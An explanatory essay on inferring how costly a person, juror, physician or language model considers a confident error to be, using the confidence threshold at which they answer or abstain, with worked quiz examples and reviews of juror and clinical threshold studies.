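# Inferring the cost of a confident error from decisions to answer or abstain

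## What does a confident error cost, and when is it worth answering?

People can often choose not to answer. An exam candidate may leave a question blank, and a doctor may withhold a diagnosis until more results arrive. Someone who answers anyway and gets it wrong has made a confident error. The cost of that error depends on the person and the setting. People rarely put a figure on it, but we can learn something about it from their decisions to answer or abstain. The more certain someone needs to be before answering, the more they act as if an error would have a high cost. This inference rests on a short expected-value calculation, which one case is enough to explain.

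Suppose a geography quiz asks Ana for the capital of Australia. She thinks it is Canberra, though Sydney keeps coming to mind. Her *credence* in Canberra is the probability she gives to that answer being right, say 0.8. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran, 2015) describes a traditional interpretation of credence, on which 0.8 means that Ana would pay anything below 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Canberra is right. Not everyone accepts this interpretation, since people do not always have such betting dispositions. Ana *asserts* if she writes "Canberra" and *abstains* if she leaves the line blank. The quiz gives one point for a right answer, takes away three for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. Such a rule, which assigns a loss to each combination of what she does and what is true, is a *loss function*, with gains counted as negative losses.

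Ana's credence is how confident she is in an answer, and it may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Calibration* is the agreement between credence and how often answers are correct. If 80% of the answers to which she assigns a credence of 0.8 are right, she is calibrated at that level. If only 60% are right, she is overconfident.

### The threshold

At a credence of 0.8, writing "Canberra" has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A blank scores 0, so she should answer. At a credence of 0.7, the expected value is −0.2, so she should leave the line blank. The credence above which she should answer is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8.

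To find it in general, write G for the gain from a right answer, L for the loss from a wrong one and p for the credence, and let abstaining be worth 0. Asserting has the higher expected value when

pG − (1 − p)L > 0.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L, and so

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, t, which is 0.75 when G = 1 and L = 3. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule with the gain fixed at 1 and the penalty written as λ, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). They gave language models penalties from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to thresholds from about 0.09 to 0.99.

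The formula also works in reverse, which is what makes it useful to an observer. If t = L/(G + L), then tG = (1 − t)L, and

L / G = t / (1 − t).

This is the *cost ratio*, the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. Anyone who knows the credence at which Ana begins to answer can compute it without seeing the rules of her quiz.

| Threshold t | Cost ratio L/G | Right answers needed to pay for one wrong answer |
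|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99 |

When the confidence threshold for answering is close to 1, a small change in it corresponds to a large change in the cost ratio. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the ratio only from 1 to about 1.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 49 to 99. An observer who misjudges the threshold by one percentage point will therefore get the ratio almost right for a bold guesser but may be off by a factor of two for a very cautious one.

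The difference in expected value between asserting and abstaining is (G + L)(p − t), so if Ana answers below her threshold or abstains above it, she loses on average (G + L) times the distance between her credence and the threshold. Wang and colleagues call this quantity regret. In Ana's quiz, answering at a credence of 0.74 loses 0.04 points on average, whereas answering at 0.25 loses 2. Mistakes close to the threshold lose little, so we would expect people to make more of them there. Regret also grows with the stakes. If an error loses 99 times what a right answer earns, answering five percentage points below the threshold loses 5 points on average, compared with 0.2 in Ana's quiz.

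The rule uses Ana's credence whether or not it is accurate. Suppose she is overconfident, and only 60% of the answers to which she assigns a credence of 0.8 are right. If she follows the rule, she answers all of them and loses an average of 0.6 points on each. An observer who used her success rate instead of her credence would infer a cost ratio of at most 1.5, although she is applying a ratio of 3. To infer a cost ratio from someone's decisions, an observer therefore needs to know their credences, and obtaining those is a separate problem.

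### The value of leaving it blank

So far a blank has been worth zero, because the quiz said so. Outside quizzes, abstaining has a value like anything else. The doctor who waits for more results loses time, and a witness who says "I don't know" may feel relief or embarrassment. Let c be the value of a right answer, w the value of a wrong one and a the value of abstaining, with a somewhere between the other two. Asserting is better when pc + (1 − p)w > a, and the threshold becomes

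t = (a − w) / (c − w).

The earlier formula is the special case in which a = 0, c = G and w = −L. In general, a right answer gains c − a and a wrong one loses a − w, both relative to abstaining. The cost ratio is then (a − w)/(c − a), and the term always has this meaning here.

A quiz can penalize errors relative to abstaining even if it deducts no points for them. Suppose a second quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for a blank. Compared with leaving a blank, a wrong answer loses 0.75 points and a right answer gains 0.25, so the cost ratio is again 3 and the threshold is 0.75, as in Ana's quiz. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the general conversion. A rule that gives t for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is equivalent to a rule that gives 0 for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, and deducts t/(1 − t) for each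 error. Kalai and colleagues have proposed writing the first of these rules into language models' prompts.

We can read a quiz's rules to see whether they penalize errors or reward blanks, but we can't read a person's values in the same way. Suppose that Ben is mortified by mistakes. Being right is worth 10 to him, silence 0 and being wrong −30. Carla minds mistakes less but likes to keep quiet. Being right is worth 10 to her, silence 5 and being wrong −10. Both have a threshold of 0.75, so given the same credences they will answer the same questions and leave the same ones blank. However many of these choices we observe, we can't tell from them whether someone is avoiding error or enjoying silence.

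If utilities only summarise choices, Ben and Carla have the same preferences as far as answering and abstaining go. Utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, and Carla's numbers are Ben's halved, with 5 added. Each scale has three values, and because the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, only one number is left to infer, the cost ratio. The difference between Ben and Carla becomes real only when some further option provides a common measure. For instance, if both value money alike on the scales just given, Ben would pay more than Carla to have a wrong answer struck from the record. Choices between answering and abstaining provide no such measure.

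### Truth, error and the reject option

The idea that caution reflects a weighing of two goals is much older than the formula. In *The Will To Believe* (1897), William James observed that "we must know the truth" and "we must avoid error" are separate commandments, although people tend to treat them as one. A person who believed nothing would obey the second but fail the first. James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James took this to mean "Better go without belief forever than believe a lie!", and compared it to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. On James's reading, Clifford's position lets L/G grow without limit, so the threshold approaches 1.

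James thought that the intellect alone could not settle the weights, and that a preference for avoiding error expresses a person's "passional" nature as much as a preference for finding truth does. He also saw that declining to decide is itself a decision that risks losing the truth. He let the balance vary with the occasion: a scientist can usually suspend judgment with little loss because the question isn't urgent, whereas a court must reach a verdict on the evidence it can get. These cases differ more in the value of abstaining than in how bad it is to be wrong, and the general formula has a separate letter for that value.

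The mathematical rule came from engineering. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input, meaning decline to classify it. In the rule's simplest form, a correct classification costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs some amount r in between. If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should classify when p is above 1 − r and reject when p is below it. This is the threshold above with c = 0, w = −1 and a = −r. With two possible classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system never rejects if r is 0.5 or more. For the same reason, someone who answers every true-or-false question shows only that, for them, the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one.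 Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when they contain errors.

The observer's task becomes harder when there are two kinds of error. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, considers a classifier with two classes and a reject option. The loss function has six entries, one for each pairing of a true class with a decision, but the classifier's behaviour depends on only two thresholds. Hu proves that at most two of the six costs are independent and points out that cost settings with quite different meanings can produce the same classifier.

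Different costs can lead to the same decisions. Suppose a clinic tells patients they have a disease when its probability is above 0.8, clears them when it is below 0.1 and refers everyone in between to a specialist. If correct answers cost nothing, one loss function that fits these decisions assigns a cost of 10 to a missed disease, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a referral. Another assigns 35 to either error, 8 to referring a patient who is ill and 3 to referring one who is healthy. At a probability of 0.8, announcing the disease and referring the patient both have an expected cost of 1 under the first scheme and 7 under the second. Clearing and referring the patient also have equal expected costs at 0.1 under each scheme, so both schemes lead to the same decision for every patient. Yet a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm under the first scheme and equally bad under the second.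 Hu advises specifying the thresholds rather than the six costs, since only the thresholds have a unique interpretation.

Philosophers arrived at the same threshold by asking how confident one must be of a claim to believe it. Easwaran imagines a Dr. Truthlove who gains R for each true belief, loses W for each false one, and scores nothing for a claim she does not believe. To maximise her expected score, she believes whatever has a probability above W/(R + W). Easwaran adds that W should be at least as large as R. Otherwise she could believe both a claim and its negation and always gain more from the true belief than she lost from the false one. For belief, the cost ratio therefore cannot sensibly fall below 1. Ana's quiz has no such minimum because she may write only one answer, and a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right is worth making if the penalty for an error is small enough.

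In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst obtains the same result by treating a belief as a bet that wins T if true and loses F if false. When T is 1 and F is 2, the threshold is two thirds. He argues that these values change with the question. Suppose that Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. Dorst finds it natural to answer "Steve" when asked "Who do you think will win?", even though Steve will more probably lose. On his account, the question lowers the penalty for naming the wrong winner from 2 to about 0.92, which brings the threshold just under 0.48. Dorst rejects the objection that the speaker is only being cooperative and doesn't believe Steve will win, because people asked who they are *certain* will win say that they are certain of nobody. If he is right, a ratio of F to T inferred from one kind of question may not hold for another,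 even in the same person.

Dorst treats credences as basic and reduces beliefs to them, whereas Easwaran treats beliefs as basic and a probability function as only a convenient summary of their pattern, so many different functions may summarise the same beliefs equally well. This disagreement matters for inferring costs, because one can solve t/(1 − t) for a person's cost ratio only if the credences are obtained independently of the decisions one wants to explain. Otherwise, the same person may be described either as a bold believer with a low threshold or as a confident believer with a high one.

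### Stated and revealed preference

We can learn what someone wants by asking them, which gives a *stated preference*, or by inferring it from what they choose among several options, which gives a *revealed preference*. The second approach comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to base the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without assumptions about the satisfaction they get from it.

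The distinction gives two numbers for the cost of an error. The *stated cost* is the cost ratio, or the threshold, that a person or a model gives when asked. The *revealed cost* is the ratio that best explains their decisions to assert or abstain, given the credences behind them. Inferring it takes one more step than inferring the value Samuelson's shopper places on a loaf of bread, because an economist can see the shopper's goods and prices but has to infer Ana's credences.

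The cost a person states for a wrong answer can differ from the cost her choices reveal. Suppose Ana says a wrong answer is ten times as bad for her as a right one is good. That puts her threshold for answering at 10/11, or about 0.91. Later, in a conversation where nobody is keeping score, she volunteers an answer in which her credence is 0.7. If she chose the better option by her own standards, her revealed cost is at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, compared with her stated cost of 10. Perhaps she has never worked out how bad errors are for her, or perhaps she answered without thinking. Her credence may also have been higher than 0.7, in which case the 2.3 figure is wrong.

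## Why not simply ask people what an error costs them?

Asking Ana for her cost ratio takes a few seconds, while an observer may have to watch her answer and abstain many times, and nobody else knows how she feels about being wrong. Asking would settle the matter if she knew why she decides as she does, had a fixed preference to report, could express it as a number and had no motive to distort it, but people often fail to meet each of these conditions.

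### From choice to report

People may not know what caused their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that we may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind our judgments. In one experiment, passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice mostly by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would. Critics replied that people do have access to their reasons under some conditions. But if Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, someone who says she hates being wrong may be applying a theory about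 herself rather than reporting what affects her decisions.

People can also give reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Participants caught only about a quarter of the switches, and some praised features that the face they had chosen lacked. Hall (*Magic at the Marketplace*, 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed at most half the time.

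These results don't show that people had no reasons for their original choices, and a shopper may care little which jam she gets. But the choice between answering and abstaining also matters little when a person is close to her threshold, and we would learn most about her cost ratio from those decisions.

Asking about a preference may create part of it, in which case even perfect introspection would not help. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles with similar expected values. For example, one gamble might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose one gamble from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen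 the safer one. A common explanation is that people focus on the amounts when naming a price and on the chances when choosing. Ana also has to name an amount when asked how many times worse an error is than a success, whereas her decision whether to write "Canberra" depends on a probability, so her stated 10 and her revealed 2.3 could be fair answers to different questions.

Some stated values are consistent with one another and still arbitrary. Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, discusses this pattern as "coherent arbitrariness", a term from work by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They first asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. Students with high digits then offered much more for the goods than students with low ones, though both groups valued a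 better bottle of wine above a lesser one. Ana might reliably say that a mistake in an exam is twice as bad as a mistake at dinner, even though the size of both figures depends on the first number she heard.

People can sound bolder than they are when a question is hypothetical, because their answers have no consequences. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) gave participants a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Participants chose the safer lottery more often when the experimenters multiplied the cash prizes by 20, but not when the same large prizes were imaginary. Someone asked to imagine a serious professional error may therefore understate how cautious she would be if she could really make one, which is a reason to look at exams and radiology, where errors have consequences.

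People may also misstate what an error costs them because they want to give a respectable answer. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the psychology, lists motives that keep people from knowing unwelcome things about themselves, but a person may also know what she does and report something better. Simon and Mahan (1971) provide some evidence of this in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*. They played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students, who deliberated in small groups and then filled in a questionnaire. It asked how probable guilt would have to be, out of ten, for them to convict, and what probability a jury has in mind when it convicts. The students' median was 9.1 for themselves and 8.1 for a jury, and the jurors' medians were 8.6 and 7.8. Expressed as the cost of a false conviction relative to a false acquittal, the students' medians correspond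 to ratios of about 10 for themselves and 4 for a jury.

Most people seem unlikely to be stricter than juries made up of people like them. The effect is not uniform, though, since the jurors' *mean* answers for themselves and for a jury were almost the same, at 7.9 and 7.7. Respondents may also have had a low opinion of group deliberation.

Finally, Ana may have no number to give. Courts don't give jurors one either, and Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) describe how reluctant courts have been to explain what proof beyond a reasonable doubt means. *The dynamics of reasonable doubt* (Scurich, 2012) recounts an experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton that kept the evidence in a mock trial the same and changed only the standard of proof. When the standards were worded in ordinary legal language, participants convicted about as often under "beyond a reasonable doubt" as under the weaker "preponderance of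 the evidence". When the experimenters gave the standards as probabilities, the stricter one produced significantly fewer convictions, so participants could use a number once they had one but had not worked one out from the phrase alone.

Asking for the cost ratio directly is no easier. William Blackstone, the 18th-century jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for convicting is about 0.91, as it was for Ana's stated cost of 10. But *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions* (Teitcher, 2017) cites surveys in which undergraduates and people eligible for jury service rated the two errors as about equally bad. That implies a threshold of 0.5, far below the 0.86 or 0.91 that Simon and Mahan's respondents gave when asked for a probability.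 So people can give answers that imply very different costs for the same error, depending on whether they are asked for the cost ratio or the probability threshold.

Blackstone's remark can also easily be misread as a forecast of how many errors of each kind there will be. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) warns that a threshold of 0.91 does not deliver ten false acquittals for each false conviction. Suppose that calibrated jurors using this threshold hear 200 cases, and that their credence in guilt is 0.95 in half of them and 0.05 in the rest. They convict 100 people, of whom 5 are innocent, and acquit 100, of whom 5 are guilty. The two kinds of error are equally common, even though the jurors treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Someone who answers "ten" to a question about errors may mean either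 how much worse a false conviction is or how many false acquittals there should be for each one.

### What jurors say and what their verdicts imply

The formula for answering and abstaining applies to verdicts if we treat convicting as asserting guilt and acquitting as declining to assert it. L is then the loss from convicting an innocent person, and G is the gain from convicting a guilty one, each compared with acquitting that person.

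Simon and Mahan asked jurors, before deliberation, for both a verdict and a probability that the defendant was guilty. Half gave the verdict first, and half gave the probability first. Those who voted guilty rated the probability of guilt at 7.8 out of ten on average in the verdict-first group and 6.8 in the other. If each juror followed the rule, her threshold was below her own rating, so the convicting jurors' thresholds averaged less than 0.78 and 0.68 in the two groups. Those limits correspond to cost ratios of about 3.5 and 2.1, while the jurors' median stated standard, 0.86, corresponds to 6.1.

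The comparison has a weakness, because the stated figure covers all the jurors, and those who voted guilty may have had lower standards than the rest. We learn little from the jurors who acquitted, because their ratings averaged about 3 out of 10, below almost any standard.

Asking for a probability may also change the verdict. Among jurors who gave the verdict first, 51% voted guilty, compared with 38% of those who gave a probability first. Among students the figures were 20% and 9%. Simon and Mahan had not expected this and suggested that giving a probability first makes people cautious. Most of the groups had about 40 people or fewer, so chance could account for the difference. If the difference is real, measuring people's credence changes the decision the observer wants to explain.

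Teitcher derived a threshold from decisions more directly. She gave 102 people recruited online a 900-word summary of a case in which a man allegedly stole $5,200 from a company safe. For half, the charge was grand theft, and for the rest, a security guard had also died and the charge included manslaughter. Each participant gave a verdict and a probability of guilt. Teitcher fitted a curve to the share of guilty verdicts at each probability and took the point where it crossed one half as the threshold. A second experiment with 297 people also varied what the judge said about the likely sentence, which gave six more thresholds.

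| Measure | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan: judges' median stated standard | 0.88 | 7.3 |
| Simon and Mahan: jurors' median stated standard | 0.86 | 6.1 |
| Simon and Mahan: students' median stated standard | 0.91 | 10.1 |
| Teitcher: derived from verdicts, theft | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| Teitcher: derived from verdicts, manslaughter | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Teitcher: lowest of the six in the second experiment | 0.59 | 1.4 |
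| Teitcher: highest of the six in the second experiment | 0.80 | 4.0 |

On these figures, people say that a false conviction is six to ten times as bad as a correct one is good, but they vote as if it were one and a half to four times as bad. This gap looks large as a ratio, though modest in percentage points. *Decision Theory and Juror Decision Making* reports a gap in the same direction, with jurors in criminal cases applying a standard well below what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means.

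The exact size of the difference is uncertain for several reasons. Teitcher did not ask her participants for a stated threshold, so the table compares different people, half a century apart, on different cases. Her estimates are also rough. The 95% interval for theft runs from 0.59 to 0.78, or from 1.4 to 3.6 as a cost ratio. And the medians do not show the most extreme answers. About a third of the judges, jurors and students told Simon and Mahan that they would need ten out of ten to convict. No finite cost ratio corresponds to that answer, and a juror who meant it could almost never convict anyone.

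Dane (1985), in *In Search of Reasonable Doubt*, had 168 psychology students read a trial transcript and sit in juries of four. He estimated their standards for conviction in four ways and checked how well each estimate reproduced their actual decisions. The jurors' own reports did better than chance, but two other methods did best. One is Simon's rank-order technique, which uses verdicts and ratings of the probability of guilt. If 40% of people convict, the threshold is set so that 40% of the ratings fall above it. The other method, from decision theory, also relies on what people say, but jurors judge how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and the researcher calculates the threshold from their answers.

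*On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt* (Dhami, 2008) compared direct ratings with a decision-theoretic method and a new one, the membership function, in which a person says how well each of a range of probabilities fits the phrase "reasonable doubt". The three methods gave significantly different thresholds, which did not correlate across people, yet all three predicted verdicts equally well. This is possible because two thresholds predict different verdicts only when the juror's probability of guilt falls between them. A juror who puts guilt at 0.3 will acquit whether her threshold is 0.6 or 0.95. In a later study with a hypothetical burglary, *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof* (Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson, 2013) found that the membership function predicted verdicts better than direct ratings did.

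The membership function may have an advantage because it does not force people to name a single point. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, note that one person may take the standard to mean any probability from around 0.5 to over 0.9, which implies cost ratios from 1 to more than 9. Such a person may know her own mind very well but have a range of probabilities that count as proof to varying degrees, and a question that demands one number makes her pick a point in that range. Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012), in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, present five experiments on cases where verdicts do not track probability, which is a problem for the derived threshold as much as for the stated one.

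### Physicians

We can compare three treatment thresholds for a doctor: the one she should have, the one she says she has, and the one that fits her decisions. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to calculate the first. Its model has two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one she treats without further tests, and in between she orders a test. Both follow from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. If no test is available, the model has a single threshold, L/(G + L), where L is the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease and G is the benefit of treating one who does.

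A researcher can find the threshold a doctor actually uses by giving her cases with different probabilities of disease and recording where her decision changes. Eisenberg and Hershey described this approach in 1983 and called the results derived thresholds. Because the probabilities vary in steps, the researcher learns only that each doctor's threshold lies between two of them. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (1986) covers how to summarise these ranges for a group of clinicians, for instance by averaging their midpoints, so that a researcher can test whether two groups differ.

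Suppose a doctor says she would treat a suspected blood clot in the lung once its probability reaches 50%, which makes her stated cost ratio 1. In the test cases, she withholds treatment at 10% and gives it at 30%. Her derived threshold is between 0.1 and 0.3, so her cost ratio is between 0.11 and 0.43, or 0.25 at the midpoint threshold of 0.2. Her stated threshold implies that treating a healthy patient is as bad as treating a sick one is good, but her decisions imply that it is only about a quarter as bad. Doctors with an effective treatment often have low thresholds, where the cost ratio is close to the threshold itself, but the gap of 30 percentage points between her stated threshold and the midpoint still changes the ratio by a factor of four.

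These numbers are invented, and the published evidence on doctors supports the method better than it supports any particular size of gap. In 2014 Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 physicians written cases of pulmonary embolism and acute leukaemia and varied how much good and harm the treatment would do. Fewer physicians chose to treat as the harms grew relative to the benefits, as the threshold model predicts. A model that added intuition and anticipated regret explained the decisions better than expected value alone. A doctor who justifies her threshold by listing benefits and harms may therefore be accurately describing only part of her reasoning.

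### Recognising a policy one cannot state

The case against self-report can be overstated. In a long line of studies on self-insight, psychologists asked people to judge many cases, such as job candidates or possible roommates, that differed on several features. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each person had given each feature, and asked the person to state those weights. The stated weights usually matched the estimates poorly, and people tended to claim they had used more features than they had. Instead of asking students to state their weights, Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty showed them several people's judgment policies, including their own, and asked which was theirs. Many students picked their own, considerably more than would have by guessing.

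So the earlier studies may have failed partly because people had trouble turning what they knew into numbers, and there might be a better way to ask about the cost of an error. Instead of asking Ana for a ratio, we could show her three lists of quiz answers and blanks, produced with cost ratios of 1, 3 and 10, and ask which is most like what she would do. She might choose correctly without thinking of a ratio. The evidence doesn't show that she would, because it concerns feature weights, not cost ratios. Lists produced with nearby ratios would also differ only in a few entries close to the threshold, and she might pick the list she admires instead of the one that matches her own behavior.

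### Description or ideal

So far we have treated a stated cost as a description that can be false. But a juror who says "nine out of ten" may be saying what she thinks a juror ought to require, rather than describing her own habits. If so, her verdicts can't refute what she said, even if they don't meet that standard.

Some of the findings fit this reading. In Dhami's second experiment, the judge's instructions about reasonable doubt significantly affected direct ratings but not the thresholds from the other two methods, as we might expect if direct ratings partly repeat what people have heard about the rule. When Simon and Mahan asked about particular crimes, the judges' medians rose only from 8.7 for petty larceny to 9.2 for murder, and the law sets one standard for all crimes. Picinali (2013), in *Two meanings of 'reasonableness'*, defends that position against scholars who use decision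 theory to argue that the standard should vary with the circumstances of the case. The jurors' medians rose from 7.5 to 9.5, which takes the cost ratio from 3 to 19. The jurors seem to have meant that convicting an innocent person of murder is much worse than convicting one of petty theft, and it is hard to call that a mistake about their own views. Teitcher's participants expected a far longer sentence for manslaughter than for theft, but the thresholds she derived from their verdicts in the first experiment did not differ significantly between the two crimes.

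Courts have also used stated figures as ideals. *Legal standards by the numbers* describes a District of Columbia robbery case in which the only evidence against a juvenile was an eyewitness who put their certainty at "seven or eight". The trial court found the juvenile guilty, but the appeals court reversed the finding, partly because the judges surveyed by Simon and Mahan had said that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires more than 70 to 80% certainty. This argument did not depend on whether those judges always followed their own figures.

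The two readings can also be true at different times. Scurich tracked mock jurors as they received evidence piece by piece and found that their implicit threshold for convicting fell when a new item made guilt more likely and rose when an item made it less likely. A juror who said 0.9 at the start may have truly held that threshold then, and lowered it as the case against the defendant grew.

One way to find out what a person's stated cost expresses is to show her how it differs from the cost her decisions imply. Suppose we tell a juror that she says she requires a 0.9 probability of guilt but convicts at 0.75. If she replies that 0.75 is evidently enough for her, her first figure was a poor description of how she decides. If she says she should have acquitted some of those people, it was a standard she endorses and failed to meet. The same distinction applies to a language model that reports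 how sure it must be before it answers. Someone predicting the juror's next verdict should use 0.75, while someone deciding on her behalf has a reason to use 0.9.

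## What does one decision to answer or abstain reveal?

We have to infer a figure such as the juror's 0.75 from her decisions, and each decision gives only partial information about it. To see how much, we assume for now that Ana has one cost ratio and always follows the rule, and that we know her credence in each answer.

If she answers at a credence of p, her threshold is no higher than p. If she abstains, it is no lower. Since L/G = t/(1 − t) rises with t, each decision also bounds the cost ratio:

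answering at p means L/G ≤ p/(1 − p),

abstaining at p means L/G ≥ p/(1 − p).

Suppose Ana answers one question at a credence of 0.8 and leaves another blank at 0.7. The answer implies that her cost ratio is at most 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the blank implies that it is at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Together, the two decisions place the ratio between about 2.33 and 4, a range that includes the 3 set by the rules of her quiz.

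Other decisions reveal much less. If Ana answers at a credence of 0.99, we learn only that her ratio is at most 99, which is true of almost anyone. If she had left that question blank, her ratio would be at least 99, which would make her extraordinarily cautious. A decision is informative when it rules out many ratios that had seemed possible, so the most informative decisions are answers at low credence and blanks at high credence.

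| Ana's credence | Decision | Bound on L/G | Range so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | answers | at most 99 | 0 to 99 |
| 0.4 | abstains | at least 0.67 | 0.67 to 99 |
| 0.9 | answers | at most 9 | 0.67 to 9 |
| 0.7 | abstains | at least 2.33 | 2.33 to 9 |
| 0.95 | answers | at most 19 | 2.33 to 9 |
| 0.8 | answers | at most 4 | 2.33 to 4 |

The answer at 0.95 added no information, because Ana had already answered at 0.9. However many decisions she makes, the range depends only on the lowest credence at which she answered and the highest at which she left a blank. Her decisions favour no ratio within that range, so an observer who wants a single number has to pick one by convention. The midpoint of the two credences, 0.75, gives a ratio of 3, while the midpoint of the two ratios is about 3.17.

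### Choosing the questions

An examiner who asks only easy questions will learn what Ana knows but almost nothing about how much she minds errors. Nine questions with credences evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9 would do better, but if her threshold is 0.75, they would show only that it is between 0.7 and 0.8. The examiner could instead find the same interval with five questions, at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and use the other four, at 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78, to narrow it to between 0.74 and 0.76, which puts the cost ratio between 2.85 and 3.17. So the questions should first cover a wide range of credences, in case the threshold is somewhere unexpected, and then cluster where it seems to be.

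In practice, an experimenter can't write a question knowing that Ana's credence in her answer will be exactly 0.74. The experimenter could ask her to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 74 of the 100 balls are red, but losing that bet may not feel the same to her as being wrong about Australia. Alternatively, the experimenter could collect many quiz questions, find out her credence in each answer, and choose among the questions on that basis.

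If the experimenter can choose each question after seeing the last decision, the search becomes much shorter. She asks a question at the middle of the remaining interval, and whatever Ana does, half of the interval drops out. Here is the search for someone whose threshold is 0.85, and whose cost ratio is therefore about 5.67:

| Question | Credence | Decision | Threshold lies between | Cost ratio lies between |
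|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | abstains | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and infinity |
| 2 | 0.75 | abstains | 0.75 and 1 | 3 and infinity |
| 3 | 0.875 | answers | 0.75 and 0.875 | 3 and 7 |
| 4 | 0.813 | abstains | 0.813 and 0.875 | 4.3 and 7 |
| 5 | 0.844 | abstains | 0.844 and 0.875 | 5.4 and 7 |
| 6 | 0.859 | answers | 0.844 and 0.859 | 5.4 and 6.1 |

After n questions the interval is 1/2ⁿ wide, so narrowing it to a width of w takes log₂(1/w) questions, rounded up. Five questions are enough for a width of 0.05 and seven for 0.01. A fixed list would need 99 questions, at evenly spaced credences, to guarantee a width of 0.01.

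A similar search can show how a doctor weighs false alarms against missed diagnoses. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, propose showing her two diagnostic classifiers that make different numbers of each error and asking which she prefers. Every trade-off between the errors corresponds to one threshold on the probability of disease, as *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) explains, so her answers can be used to find the threshold she likes best. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a version for human subjects that stops once the search interval is 0.05 or less. This version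 needs up to three comparisons to halve the interval, whereas one decision to answer or abstain halves it if the credence is known.

Halving the interval makes sense if all thresholds are equally likely. If we already know that most people's thresholds lie between 0.6 and 0.8, it is better to start at the median threshold. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues generalize this idea in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*. Their method starts with a probability for each possible value of a preference, updates the probabilities after each response and selects the question expected to be most informative. They used it to measure people's attitudes to risk and delay, not the cost of errors. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 Americans, they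 also found its estimates more stable over time and quicker to collect.

### High thresholds

The search locates the threshold equally precisely wherever it lies, but it pins down the cost ratio less precisely near certainty, because the ratio, t/(1 − t), rises faster as the threshold t approaches 1. Its slope is 1/(1 − t)², which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 400 at 0.95 and 10,000 at 0.99. If Ana abstains at a confidence of 0.95 and answers at 0.99, we know her threshold to within four percentage points, but her cost ratio could be anything from 19 to 99.

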